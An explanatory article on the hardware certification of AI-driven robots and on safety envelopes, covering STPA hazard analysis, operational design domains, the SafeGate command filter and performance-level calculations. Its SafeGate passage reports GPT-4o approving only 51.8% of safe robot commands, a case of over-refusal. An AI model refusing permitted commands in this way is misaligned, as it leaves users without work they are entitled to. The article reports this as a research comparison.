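# Platform certification and safety envelopes for autonomous robots, vehicles and drones

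## What is certified, and what a safety envelope is

Software chooses the movements of autonomous robots, driverless vehicles and self-piloting drones, and a growing share of that software consists of large AI models trained on data. Two safeguards do not depend on the software choosing well. The first is hardware certification, in which engineers, and often an outside body, check the physical machine against published requirements before it is put to work. The second is a safety envelope, which is the set of states and actions allowed to the machine, together with the means of keeping it within that set. A speed limit near people is a typical part of an envelope. Both safeguards are older than machine learning, and most of their vocabulary comes from factory machinery.

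### One robot, three parts

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), Gianpiero Negri, head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse robot in which the parts are easy to tell apart. The robot carries inventory pods and single items between storage and picking stations around the clock, at up to 2.0 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. It shares the floor with pickers, maintenance staff and supervisors.

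The platform is the physical machine, which stays the same when someone loads different software. It consists of the motors, brakes, power supply, low-level control electronics and sensors. This robot has a forward-facing depth camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and sweeps a full circle 30 times a second out to a nominal 25 m.

The AI model is the learned software that interprets sensor data and instructions and proposes actions. Here it mostly handles perception. A neural network with 180 million parameters merges the laser and camera data into an estimate of what surrounds the robot, and separate planning and control programs then choose the route and drive the wheels. Newer robots use the model for more than perception. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the red box on the cart", directly into robot movements.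 *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that end-to-end models now control the high-level behaviour of many such robots. A model like this may produce no separate route or plan for an engineer to inspect before the motors get their commands.

Negri's envelope caps the robot's speed at 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and at 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The robot must also stay farther from anyone than its braking distance and keep out of restricted zones. An envelope also needs a mechanism to enforce its limits. The starting design in Negri's analysis has a crude proximity check that either lets the robot carry on or triggers an emergency stop. He proposes adding a safety supervisor, the general term for a simpler, separately assured component that checks the AI model's proposed actions and can change or block them. His version, still in development, could slow the robot in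 steps as well as stop it.

In practice the three parts depend on one another. A rule about braking distance works only if the brakes can meet it, and Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, points out that no AI can overcome the limits that speed, mass and traction set on braking. More worryingly, the envelope can also depend on the AI model. A cap of 1.0 m/s near people does nothing if the robot has not detected the person, and in Negri's starting design the stop command relies on the AI perception for its picture of the world. An envelope of that kind misses what the model misses, so it is worth asking where any proposed envelope gets its information.

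### Hazard, risk, safety function, operating conditions

A hazard is a condition of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the robot travelling fast close to a person. Machinery standards define the term more broadly. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, counts any potential source of harm (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025), so live charging contacts within reach of a hand are also a hazard. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) records that a third draft went to ballot on 20 July 2026. The 2010 edition stands until the new one replaces it.

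Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same robot at the same speed poses a high risk in an aisle where pickers walk all day and very little risk in one nobody can enter. ISO breaks the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the likelihood of the dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it begins.

A safety function is a function whose failure would increase risk. *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the American National Standards Institute's guide to the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, gives examples that fit the robot: brakes that engage automatically when the power supply fails, and a stop that triggers when the truck exceeds its rated speed. A barcode reader that confirmed which pod the robot had picked up would not be a safety function, because its failure would cause a wrong order but not an injury.

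A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed and approved for. For Negri's robot, these are an indoor warehouse with a structured layout, lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, people present at all times, and at most 40 robots per zone. A forty-first robot in the zone, or a corner lit at 500 lux (roughly office level), takes the robot outside its domain even though nothing on it has broken.

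### Who certifies

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. Under the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the manufacturer carries out this procedure for most machines without outside involvement. It assesses the risks, compiles the evidence, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. A company that builds robots for its own warehouses counts as a manufacturer and must also follow this procedure. Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) describes the regulation as mandatory from 20 January 2027.

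Some categories of machine carry what the regulation calls a "serious inherent potential risk". For the riskier ones, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. For the rest, the maker may assess its own work if it follows the European standards for that category. One common route is type-examination, in which the notified body examines the design once and the maker is then responsible for every machine built to that design.

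Strictly speaking, certification is an independent body's written confirmation that a product meets stated requirements. In everyday use, the word also covers the maker's own declaration, as in "self-certified", so a company that calls its robot certified may have signed the declaration itself, as the maker of the warehouse robot could.

Under type approval, the state decides whether a product may be sold. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of road vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The warehouse robot does not need type approval, but a driverless van from the same company would, because the machinery regulation excludes motor vehicles and means of transport by air, which other laws cover.

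### Component, machine, site

A certificate may cover a single part (such as an emergency stop device or laser scanner), the whole robot, or the robot as installed in a particular building. The American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots follow this progression, as ANSI explains. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer builds it. Part 2 covers robots and fleets that an integrator has adapted to one application and environment, and Part 3, new in 2026, sets out what the user must do to keep them safe there.

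A robot can be unsafe even if each of its parts is certified. The driverless-truck standard requires brakes that stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, for a specified speed, load, gradient and floor friction. On a newly sealed, slippery floor, the truck may need more distance to stop than the scanner's range allows, even though the brakes and scanner both perform as certified. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls this cross-layer non-compositionality, meaning that parts that pass on their own fail together because their assumptions do not match.

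*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an experiment that surrounded a Unitree G1, a commercial two-legged robot, with a conventional certified chain of devices that detects a person, evaluates the situation and sends a stop command by radio. Although this chain is certified, the paper does not claim certification for the complete robot. Classical standards assume that a machine is safe once it loses power, but a two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance.

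### Why a certificate names a use

A robot's risk depends on who is nearby and what the floor is like, so nobody can measure it without specifying the conditions the robot will operate in. The evidence is limited too, because every test takes place under particular conditions. Exponent gives the example of a mobile robot that its developers validated for a mapped warehouse aisle, with the expected lighting, floor and traffic, but not for the loading dock, where obstacles behave less predictably.

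In the final draft of the driverless-truck standard, ISO (2023) explicitly excludes the additional hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres, public roads and zones open to the public, and notes that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety. The American series is written mainly for places where the people around the robot have been trained, unlike, for example, a school group touring a warehouse.

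Both the European regulation and ISO's draft require designers to look beyond the stated use and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. A tired picker riding on the robot is a plausible example.

### Alignment and benchmarks

Model-level alignment aims to make the AI model itself intend and choose acceptable actions, through training and testing. For a chatbot, this mostly concerns text, such as refusing a harmful request. Feng and colleagues argue that text-based alignment does not carry over to robots on its own, because it never checks a movement against the geometry, the surroundings or the hardware, and an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous motion.

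A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or scenarios with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. Negri sets a similar test for his robot's perception, which must detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. If each scenario contains one hazard, a system could miss 1,000 of them and still pass.

### Three assumptions of classical machine safety

According to Negri, the classical standards assume that designers fully specify a machine's behaviour at design time, can list its possible faults, and need to validate it only once. In his view, none of these assumptions holds for AI-driven robots in fleets of a million or more.

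Certification has traditionally assumed that a machine's behaviour is specified. An automated cart that follows a strip on the floor does what its program lists, so an engineer can read off its response to each input. Nobody wrote such a list for a neural network with 180 million parameters. Once developers freeze the network, it may be as repeatable as the cart's program, but there is no description of its behaviour to check it against. Regulators and standards bodies have responded by specifying limits on behaviour instead. The European Union requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine never cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". An ISO technical report on machine learning in machinery, which AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021) summarises, covers only systems designed to act within specific limits. The old assumption therefore survives in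 a weaker form. The safety envelope is a statement of what the machine cannot do, which designers must be able to give even if they do not know what it will do.

Listing faults works well for hardware. Engineers consider how each part could fail, such as a worn brake or a broken cable, and trace the consequences. Learned perception can fail even when every part is working. In one scenario in Negri's analysis, the robot overlooks staff in yellow vests because its training data did not match them. Exponent distinguishes faults from cases like this, in which a system works as intended but still falls short. The car industry has a standard for such cases, ISO 21448. No one can list every combination of clothing, posture and light. The draft revision of ISO 12100 adds unintended self-evolving AI behaviour to its causes of malfunction, but does not specify what forms that behaviour might take.

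One-time validation can become outdated even if the model never changes, because the warehouse does. In another of Negri's scenarios, the colour of the lighting shifts and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. Brakes wear too, but an inspector knows what to measure. Retraining makes validation harder still. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey with criteria for industrial readiness, calls for fresh verification after any retraining and for separate safety logic that learning cannot bypass. Humanoids that keep learning after delivery would need approval for each update, but *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) finds no clear way in current standards to recertify them.

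Negri's verdict is too broad if it covers the whole robot. Classical methods still work on the platform, because the brakes, wiring and emergency stop behave as their designers specified and fail in ways that engineers can list. These methods also work on a supervisor simple enough to analyse, so there is good reason to keep the platform and the supervisor separate from the AI model.

A serious objection is that these safeguards may add little if the robot's model already behaves well. Suppose its network became better at noticing people than any laser scanner, and its training made it reliably careful around them. An envelope that holds the robot to 0.5 m/s would then delay it at every encounter, and ISO warns that people have an incentive to bypass safety measures that slow production. Certification also takes time and money.

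## How hazards are turned into operating limits

Negri's speed caps near people came from a hazard analysis. Engineers doing this kind of analysis start from the harm they want to prevent, work out how the machine could cause it, and choose limits that would stop it. ISO 12100 sets the order in which they should consider remedies, and it places at least one other remedy ahead of a speed cap that depends on detecting people.

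### Design it out, guard against it, warn

Under ISO's draft revision, the designer first defines the machine's limits: its uses, its range of movement, its service intervals, and the people likely to be near it, from trained operators to visiting children. The draft also mentions limits on any AI, such as the type of data used to train it. The designer then lists the tasks people perform around the machine, including cleaning it and clearing jams, and looks for hazards in each.

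When a risk is too high, the designer must first try inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard by changing the machine itself. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a robot geared to reach no more than 1.0 m/s has at most a quarter of the energy of the same robot at 2.0 m/s, whatever its software does. If inherently safe design is impractical or insufficient, the designer adds safeguards, such as fences or scanners that stop the machine when someone approaches. Warnings, instructions and training address any remaining risk. Keyence's *3-step Method* explains that the 2010 edition uses the same order.

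ISO uses this order because built-in characteristics tend to stay effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. Only a design change can eliminate a hazard altogether.

Negri's speed caps are safeguards in this scheme. His robot can still travel at 2.0 m/s and slows only when it detects someone. A gearbox that limited it to 0.5 m/s everywhere would protect people even if every sensor failed, but each trip would take four times as long. The conditional cap avoids most of that delay, but it protects people only if the robot detects them.

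### Harm when every part works

The traditional way to find hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a part-by-part search for faults such as worn brakes and broken cables. Because FMEA starts from failures, it can miss the causes of accidents in which no part fails.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes such an accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in 2018. A robot punctured a can of bear repellent while operating as its designers intended. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The safety system took no account of what the robot was carrying.

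System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers these cases as well as failures. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands to a physical process, receives feedback, and keeps an internal picture of the process, called its process model. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit each command, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. They then look for reasons the controller might do so. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the standard manual.

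*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, producing a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer's process model then showed the lander on the ground, so the computer disabled the thruster and the lander crashed. Inspecting the thruster and computer for broken parts would have found none.

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA on safety-critical software scored 12% higher for effectiveness than people who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. The gain is useful but modest, and the experiment did not involve learned software. A team can also use both methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists both among the company's tools and describes STPA as useful for finding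 dangerous interactions between components that are not obvious.

Analysts using STPA draw the diagram of controllers and feedback themselves, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the method cannot guarantee that this model is complete. If they leave out the cargo, they can miss hazards from items such as bear repellent.

### From a dead worker to a 100 ms requirement

Negri's analysis, presented in March 2026, begins with three losses: a worker injured or killed, damage to the warehouse or equipment, and downtime. Because downtime counts as a loss, a robot that stops for no reason is also a problem. It would not be one under ISO 12100, which covers only harm to people.

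Three hazards lead to these losses. The robot may touch or come very close to a person, travel at speed near one, or enter a restricted zone or get stuck. Negri turns each hazard into a constraint. For travelling at speed, the constraint is a cap of 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m, but he does not derive these numbers. STPA can show that a robot needs a speed limit near people, but the value has to come from braking performance and injury data, and machine standards provide a separation-distance formula for this.

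The analysis then lists nine unsafe control actions. Three involve the stop command, which may never be given, be given too late, or last too long because the software misclassifies an object as a person. In another, the robot starts moving again because the AI model's confidence has recovered, even though someone is still 0.8 m away.

A robot that gets too close to a worker can kill them, so it must always stay farther from people than its braking distance. It violates this constraint if someone is within braking distance and the controller sends no stop command. This can happen even when both the robot and its lidar are working normally. For example, a second robot, also working normally, drives past and blocks the lidar for 67 ms, and a person steps into the hidden area. The perception software still shows clear floor there, so the controller sends no stop command.

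At 30 sweeps a second, two sweeps take 67 ms, and at 2.0 m/s the robot covers 13 cm in that time. Negri requires the stop command to follow within 100 ms of detecting the person in 95% of cases, and always within 150 ms. A 100 ms delay adds 20 cm, so the robot may travel 33 cm before the brakes receive a command. A rule that kept the robot exactly one braking distance away would not allow for those 33 cm.

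The requirement also has a gap, because the 100 ms start only when the robot detects the person. This excludes the 67 ms blind spot and would exclude a much longer one. Negri has a separate requirement to slow to 0.5 m/s when inputs look unfamiliar or a sensor degrades, but it allows 2.0 s, about thirty times as long as the blind spot. A rule that treated every hidden patch of floor as occupied would address the problem more directly, but the robot would then have to slow down whenever another robot passed.

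The remaining requirement is 98% hazard detection across 50,000 scenarios. The 1,000 misses it allows could all involve the same danger, such as failing to detect staff in yellow vests. Negri assigns this requirement and the 100 ms one to the robot's existing controller and AI perception, not to the new supervisor. There is little guidance for this arrangement, since ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery (2021) excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

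Other requirements are easier to test because they concern ordinary engineering. In one scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency stop message and the robot cannot tell that it missed anything. Negri therefore requires the robot to acknowledge each safety command within 10 ms. If it does not, the command is resent up to three times, so that every command arrives within 50 ms.

He concludes that his design, the Runtime Safety Supervisor, satisfies all eight requirements. The design was still a proposal at that point, and he had not yet scheduled either the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month field validation with 120. Amazon does not appear to have published results from either by early December 2026.

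### Writing down the assumptions, and noticing when they fail

Every number in such an analysis holds only under certain conditions, which engineers record in the operational design domain. Those conditions change in several of Negri's causal scenarios.

| Condition | What the domain records | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,000 to 10,000 lux, fluorescent and LED | Colour temperature shifts from 4,000 K to 5,500 K | Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months |
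| Robots | At most 40 per zone | 50 robots share a system designed for 20 | Delay grows from 22 ms to 180 ms |
| People | Present continuously | 15 people and 8 robots share one scene | Total delay reaches 116 ms, with every component within specification |
| Floor layout | Structured | Someone moves a stack of pallets | The robot's position estimate is off by more than 0.2 m |

Only the 50 robots clearly break a recorded limit. The new lighting is a different colour but may be just as bright, so a light meter reading could still be within the limit. The domain has no limit on the number of people. Even the fleet limit is doubtful, because it allows 40 robots in a zone when, according to the scenario, the system was designed for 20.

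*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general problem behind the lighting example. Engineers define a domain by real-world conditions such as brightness or weather, but a learned model is sensitive to properties of its input data, and the two sets of boundaries do not always match. One remedy is to translate the domain into image characteristics and monitor those.

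An operational design domain written as a table of separate ranges is easy to check, but it cannot express a rule such as "fewer robots when more people are present", which the 116 ms scenario requires. Many researchers instead represent the domain as a region in a space with one dimension per condition. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that convex regions with flat sides cannot capture nonlinear relationships between conditions. Its method derives the region from data but does not use neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a learned detector would itself need training, assurance and an operational design domain.

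A written domain limits operation only if a monitor checks it while the system is running. In a case study on automated driving, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) splits the argument for such a monitor into parts. The vehicle must correctly measure conditions such as road type and snowfall, recognise from them that it has left its domain, and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable state such as being parked off the road. The paper treats exits from the domain as inevitable in open surroundings, so responding to them matters as much as preventing them.

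A vehicle that does not detect that it has left its operational design domain may keep driving normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a vehicle that can still drive but can no longer perform the minimal risk manoeuvre. If a fault then occurred, a safe stop could depend on luck. The paper also warns that a sharp threshold can make a vehicle switch repeatedly in and out of its domain, for example when the limit is a network delay of 250 ms and the delay hovers around that value. A common engineering fix is to allow re-entry only once the delay has fallen well below the exit threshold. Acting early also helps. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that reduce a vehicle's operation as it approaches a limit, before normal driving becomes unsafe.

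### A robot whose tasks nobody can list

All of this assumes that engineers know what the robot is for. Negri's robot does one job, so he could go through its commands one at a time. A household robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no fixed list of commands to go through.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) separates physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from what it calls semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and what people do with them. A one-year-old can choke on an uncut blueberry even if the robot that handed it over moved slowly and touched nobody. The paper describes listing all semantic safety constraints as infeasible.

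The most cautious approach is to restrict the robot to approved tasks and analyse each of them. This fits ISO 12100 well, because intended use is already one of the limits the designer must set. It would help to classify humanoids by physical capability, behaviour and intended use, as a working group of the engineering association IEEE has proposed, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. But restricting a general-purpose robot to, say, twelve tasks makes it much less general. Approval by task can also miss hazards. The New Jersey robot was doing a routine job when it encountered a hazardous can.

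Other researchers want software to do a new hazard analysis for each instruction. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that earlier automated tools fail for these robots because they start from a fixed list of functions, such as "Navigate" and "Lift". It proposes deriving safety requirements from the instruction by reasoning about combinations of attributes.

SafeGate, presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), is the most fully tested of these proposals. Suppose someone tells a robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter. A large language model looks for hazards in the command alone, then in the command plus the room, then with any information it has about the daughter. Software matches each hazard to a template written by people. Using fixed rules, the system rejects the command if a severe hazard has no remedy,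 asks a question if it lacks an important fact, such as the daughter's age, and otherwise approves the command together with a contract. The contract lists conditions that must hold throughout, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot. A logic solver checks the robot's plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor keeps checking during the task.

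On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate approved none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier constraint-based systems approved 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. The language model GPT-4o, when asked to judge each command directly, also approved no unsafe ones, but it approved only 51.8% of the safe ones. Compared with GPT-4o, SafeGate's more elaborate structure therefore mainly allowed the robot to accept more safe commands. SafeGate did worse than GPT-4o on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification in 28.3% of cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. The reported results from tests on a physical robot are only qualitative.

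The contract can cover only the hazards that the language model identifies. If the model identifies a hazard that has no template, the system asks the user to create the template, so a householder may end up writing a safety specification. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) argue in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a tool that analyses hazards is itself safety-relevant, and they ran STPA on one. The hazards they found include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

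*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes using machine learning to set the envelope. A simulator generates scenes around known hazards, from comfortable to nearly disastrous, and a model trained on these scenes estimates how close a street robot is to the edge of safe operation. As the margin shrinks, the robot slows down, changes course or hands over to a simpler controller. Odinokov and Yavorskiy have not yet reported any tests. The proposal also brings back the difficulty that envelopes are meant to avoid, because the boundary now comes from a learned model whose training scenes are based on hazards already listed.

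*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026) suggests that robots should also check during operation whether the assumptions behind their safety rules still hold, and restrict their behaviour when they do not. This would help with the moved pallets, but it is less clear how it would help with the blueberry, where the necessary rule was never written.

For a general-purpose robot, the physical part of the envelope is much more dependable than the semantic part. A cap on speed or force applies whether the robot is folding laundry or repairing a car, so nobody has to foresee the task. A semantic check needs nearly as broad an understanding as the model it supervises, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such guardrails may have to be "safety generalists". They add that hardware limits what any safety software can do, since a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled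 milk. Even a force cap works only if the robot can measure force and its electronics reliably cut the motor's power when the reading is too high.

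## How the hardware platform is certified

A speed or force limit can't protect people if the relay that should cut the motor's power has welded shut. Two standards deal with such failures. ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related controls of machinery, and IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in any industry. Both grade the reliability of a complete safety function, from the sensor that detects the danger to the brake that stops the machine.

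### From scanner to brake

A protective stop is automatic, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers, usually by pressing a red button. On a conventional warehouse robot, the protective stop starts with a safety laser scanner, which measures distances across a horizontal plane near the floor and signals when anything enters a zone the installer has set around the robot. The scanner needs no learned software because it does not distinguish a person from a box.

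The scanner has two output wires. Both carry a voltage while the zone is clear, and the scanner switches both off when something enters. A cut cable therefore stops the robot just as a person in the zone would. A safety controller, a small computer used only for this work, monitors both wires. When the voltage drops, it signals the motor drives to slow the robot, then opens two contactors (heavy-duty relays) to disconnect the motors. Springs apply the brakes and electricity holds them off, so they also engage if the battery dies.

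With this design, many faults, such as a cut cable, only stop the robot unnecessarily. A contactor with welded contacts is more dangerous because it keeps supplying power to the motors after the controller signals it to open, and nobody may notice the fault until they need to stop the robot. The dangerous failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour that would prevent a safety function from working, so it includes welded contactors but not cut cables.

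### Failures per hour

The stop works only if the scanner, controller, contactors and brakes all work, so their dangerous failure rates add. Suppose the scanner's rate is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the controller's is 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the contactors and brakes together contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 390 years of continuous running.

ISO 13849-1 converts such totals into performance levels, from a (lowest) to e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, though machinery rarely needs SIL 4. The two scales correspond for functions that a machine uses often.

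| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, running continuously | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The example falls in range d. If the scanner, the controller and the brakes each had a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, each would fall in range d, but the complete stop would have a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and fall in range c. A "PL d" rating on a scanner's data sheet therefore covers only the scanner.

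Designers choose the level a function needs based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Under the decision chart in ISO 13849-1, a robot needs a stop at level d if it could permanently injure people who are near it all day but can usually step aside. If they could hardly avoid the injury, the stop needs level e.

A fleet of a million robots, the scale Negri has in mind, would run for 8.76 billion hours in a year of continuous work. At level d, between 876 and 8,760 protective stops would fail dangerously in that year. A failed stop hurts someone only if a person then gets in the robot's way and nothing else halts it, but in a fleet that large, people will sometimes be hurt.

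### Two channels and what they share

The two contactors illustrate how designers get from level c to level d or e. If the robot had only one contactor, and its contacts welded shut at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the stop's last stage would fail at that same rate, which is within the range for level c. The robot in this example runs around the clock for ten years, so its service life T is 87,600 hours.

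A second contactor in series gives the controller another way to cut the power, so the stage fails only if both contactors weld. If nobody checks them, the first weld can go unnoticed for years because the other contactor still stops the robot. After t hours, the chance that one of the two has welded is roughly 2λt, and the other then welds at the rate λ. Averaged over the ten years, T, the rate of losing both is about λ²T, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is only about six times lower than the rate for a single contactor.

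Self-diagnosis makes the second contactor much more useful. Each contactor has an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that signals to the controller whether the contactor opened. If it did not, the controller prevents the robot from restarting. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous faults that such checks detect. With 90% coverage, only a tenth of first faults go undetected, and the rate drops to λ²(1 − DC)T, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 57 times lower than with one contactor.

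All of this assumes that the contactors fail independently. In reality, one voltage surge can weld both, and if both came from the same faulty batch they may wear out together. Engineers describe this with a factor β, the fraction of dangerous failures that affect both channels at once. A simplified version of the formula in IEC 62061, the machinery standard based on IEC 61508, is:

rate ≈ (1 − β)² λ² (1 − DC) T + βλ

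The first term covers two separate failures, and the second covers shared ones. The formula omits a small term for a second fault that occurs before the next check, but the omission hardly matters if the robot stops at least once a day.

| Design | β | Dangerous failures per hour | Range | Gain over one contactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contactor | – | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | c | – |
| Two, unmonitored | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 6 times |
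| Two, monitored | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 57 times |
| Two, monitored | 2% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 27 times |
| Two, monitored | 5% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 15 times |
| Two, monitored | 10% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 9 times |

At a β of 10%, almost nine-tenths of the remaining rate comes from shared causes, so better monitoring could remove only the rest. A third identical contactor would not help much, since the surge would reach it too.

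Designers lower β by separating the channels, protecting them against surges, and using different components in each. ISO 13849-1 awards points for these measures and requires a two-channel design to score at least 65 out of 100. β is the least reliable number in the calculation because nobody measures it on the robot, yet the difference between 2% and 5% decides the grade in the example.

A high performance level under ISO 13849-1 requires a suitable circuit structure as well as a low calculated failure rate. The standard divides circuit structures into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. In category 4, the function must also survive a build-up of undetected faults. A single unmonitored channel can reach performance level c at most, however good its parts are.

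### Errors that have no rate

A contactor that welds shut worked properly when it left the factory and later failed through wear and chance, so a failure rate can sensibly describe this kind of fault. A design or software error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. It has no comparable rate, and adding a second channel with the same error does not prevent the failure.

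The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is the best-known example of a software fault disabling both a computer and its backup. The rocket carried two identical navigation computers, one active and one in reserve, running software from the earlier Ariane 4. The new rocket's faster flight path produced a number too large for the software to store. Both computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, though neither had a hardware fault, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

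Both safety standards therefore control such errors through the development process. Engineers write down each requirement and trace it to a test, restrict the programming language to constructs they can analyse, have other people review the work, and repeat the checks after every change. IEC 61508 requires more of these measures at higher safety integrity levels. An assessor who approves the process judges that serious errors are unlikely, but has no measured error rate to support that judgement.

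Makers often call a component "SIL 3 capable" if they developed it under a process strict enough for SIL 3. Designers may then use it in a SIL 3 function, but the function still needs its own assessment.

### What ISO 10218-1 asks of industrial robots

General standards explain how to grade a safety function but don't specify which functions a robot needs. For industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists them. Part 1 covers the robot itself, treated as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers the finished application. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years.

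The standard has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. Other requirements cover speed monitoring, unexpected start-up, and what the robot does when power fails or a component malfunctions. Manufacturers can confine the robot's movement with mechanical stops or software, and the standard covers both. It also covers functions that limit stopping time and distance, because a robot that takes too long to stop can still hit someone.

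The 2011 edition set one general benchmark for safety-related controls, performance level d with a category 3 structure, but allowed a different one if a risk assessment justified it. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements. Class I is for small robots that can exert little force, and a new test measures each arm's maximum force. An annex that is mandatory for claiming conformity now covers each safety function separately. According to The Robot Report, the aim was to make explicit the requirements that were only implied in the old edition.

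The requirements for cybersecurity that affects safety are also new. An intruder could defeat the stop by altering the scanner's protective zone, without breaking any part, and failure rates do not account for this.

The revision also incorporates an earlier specification on robots that work close to people. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm with padded covers and force sensors may be harmless when it hands over cardboard boxes but dangerous if an integrator fits it with a knife.

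ISO 10218 is a standard for workplaces that exclude the public and contain only working adults. A walking robot could meet every requirement in ISO 10218-1 and still fall on someone. Akshay Chalana, commenting on The Robot Report's article, notes that the new edition can include an arm on a mobile platform, or a humanoid, but does not govern the hazards of its mobility.

### Tests on the physical machine

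Failure-rate calculations assume that the brakes are strong enough when they engage. Engineers have to test this, and the 2025 edition includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. Robot makers commonly publish results for several combinations of speed, load and reach, because a fully extended arm with a heavy load takes longer to stop.

For a vehicle-like robot, braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. A robot moving at 2.0 m/s stops in 1.0 m if its brakes slow it at 2.0 m/s², but needs 1.33 m if hot or worn brakes slow it at only 1.5 m/s². The installer must use the longer distance and add the distance the robot travels before the brakes engage.

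Cold thickens lubricants and weakens batteries, while heat shortens the life of electronic components, so the failure rates in the calculation are valid only within a stated temperature range. Test engineers run the equipment at both ends of that range and cycle it between them. Some developers borrow requirements from cars. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Hezi Saar of the chip-design company Synopsys mentions an automotive grade for chips that must work from −40°C to 105°C.

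Radios, welding equipment and the robot's own motor drives can induce false signals in its wiring. To test for this, engineers expose the electronics to strong radio fields in a shielded chamber and inject bursts of voltage into the cables. Ordinary equipment passes if it keeps working. A safety function may also pass if the interference disrupts it, provided the robot always ends up in a defined safe state. These tests are also relevant to β, because one burst can reach both channels.

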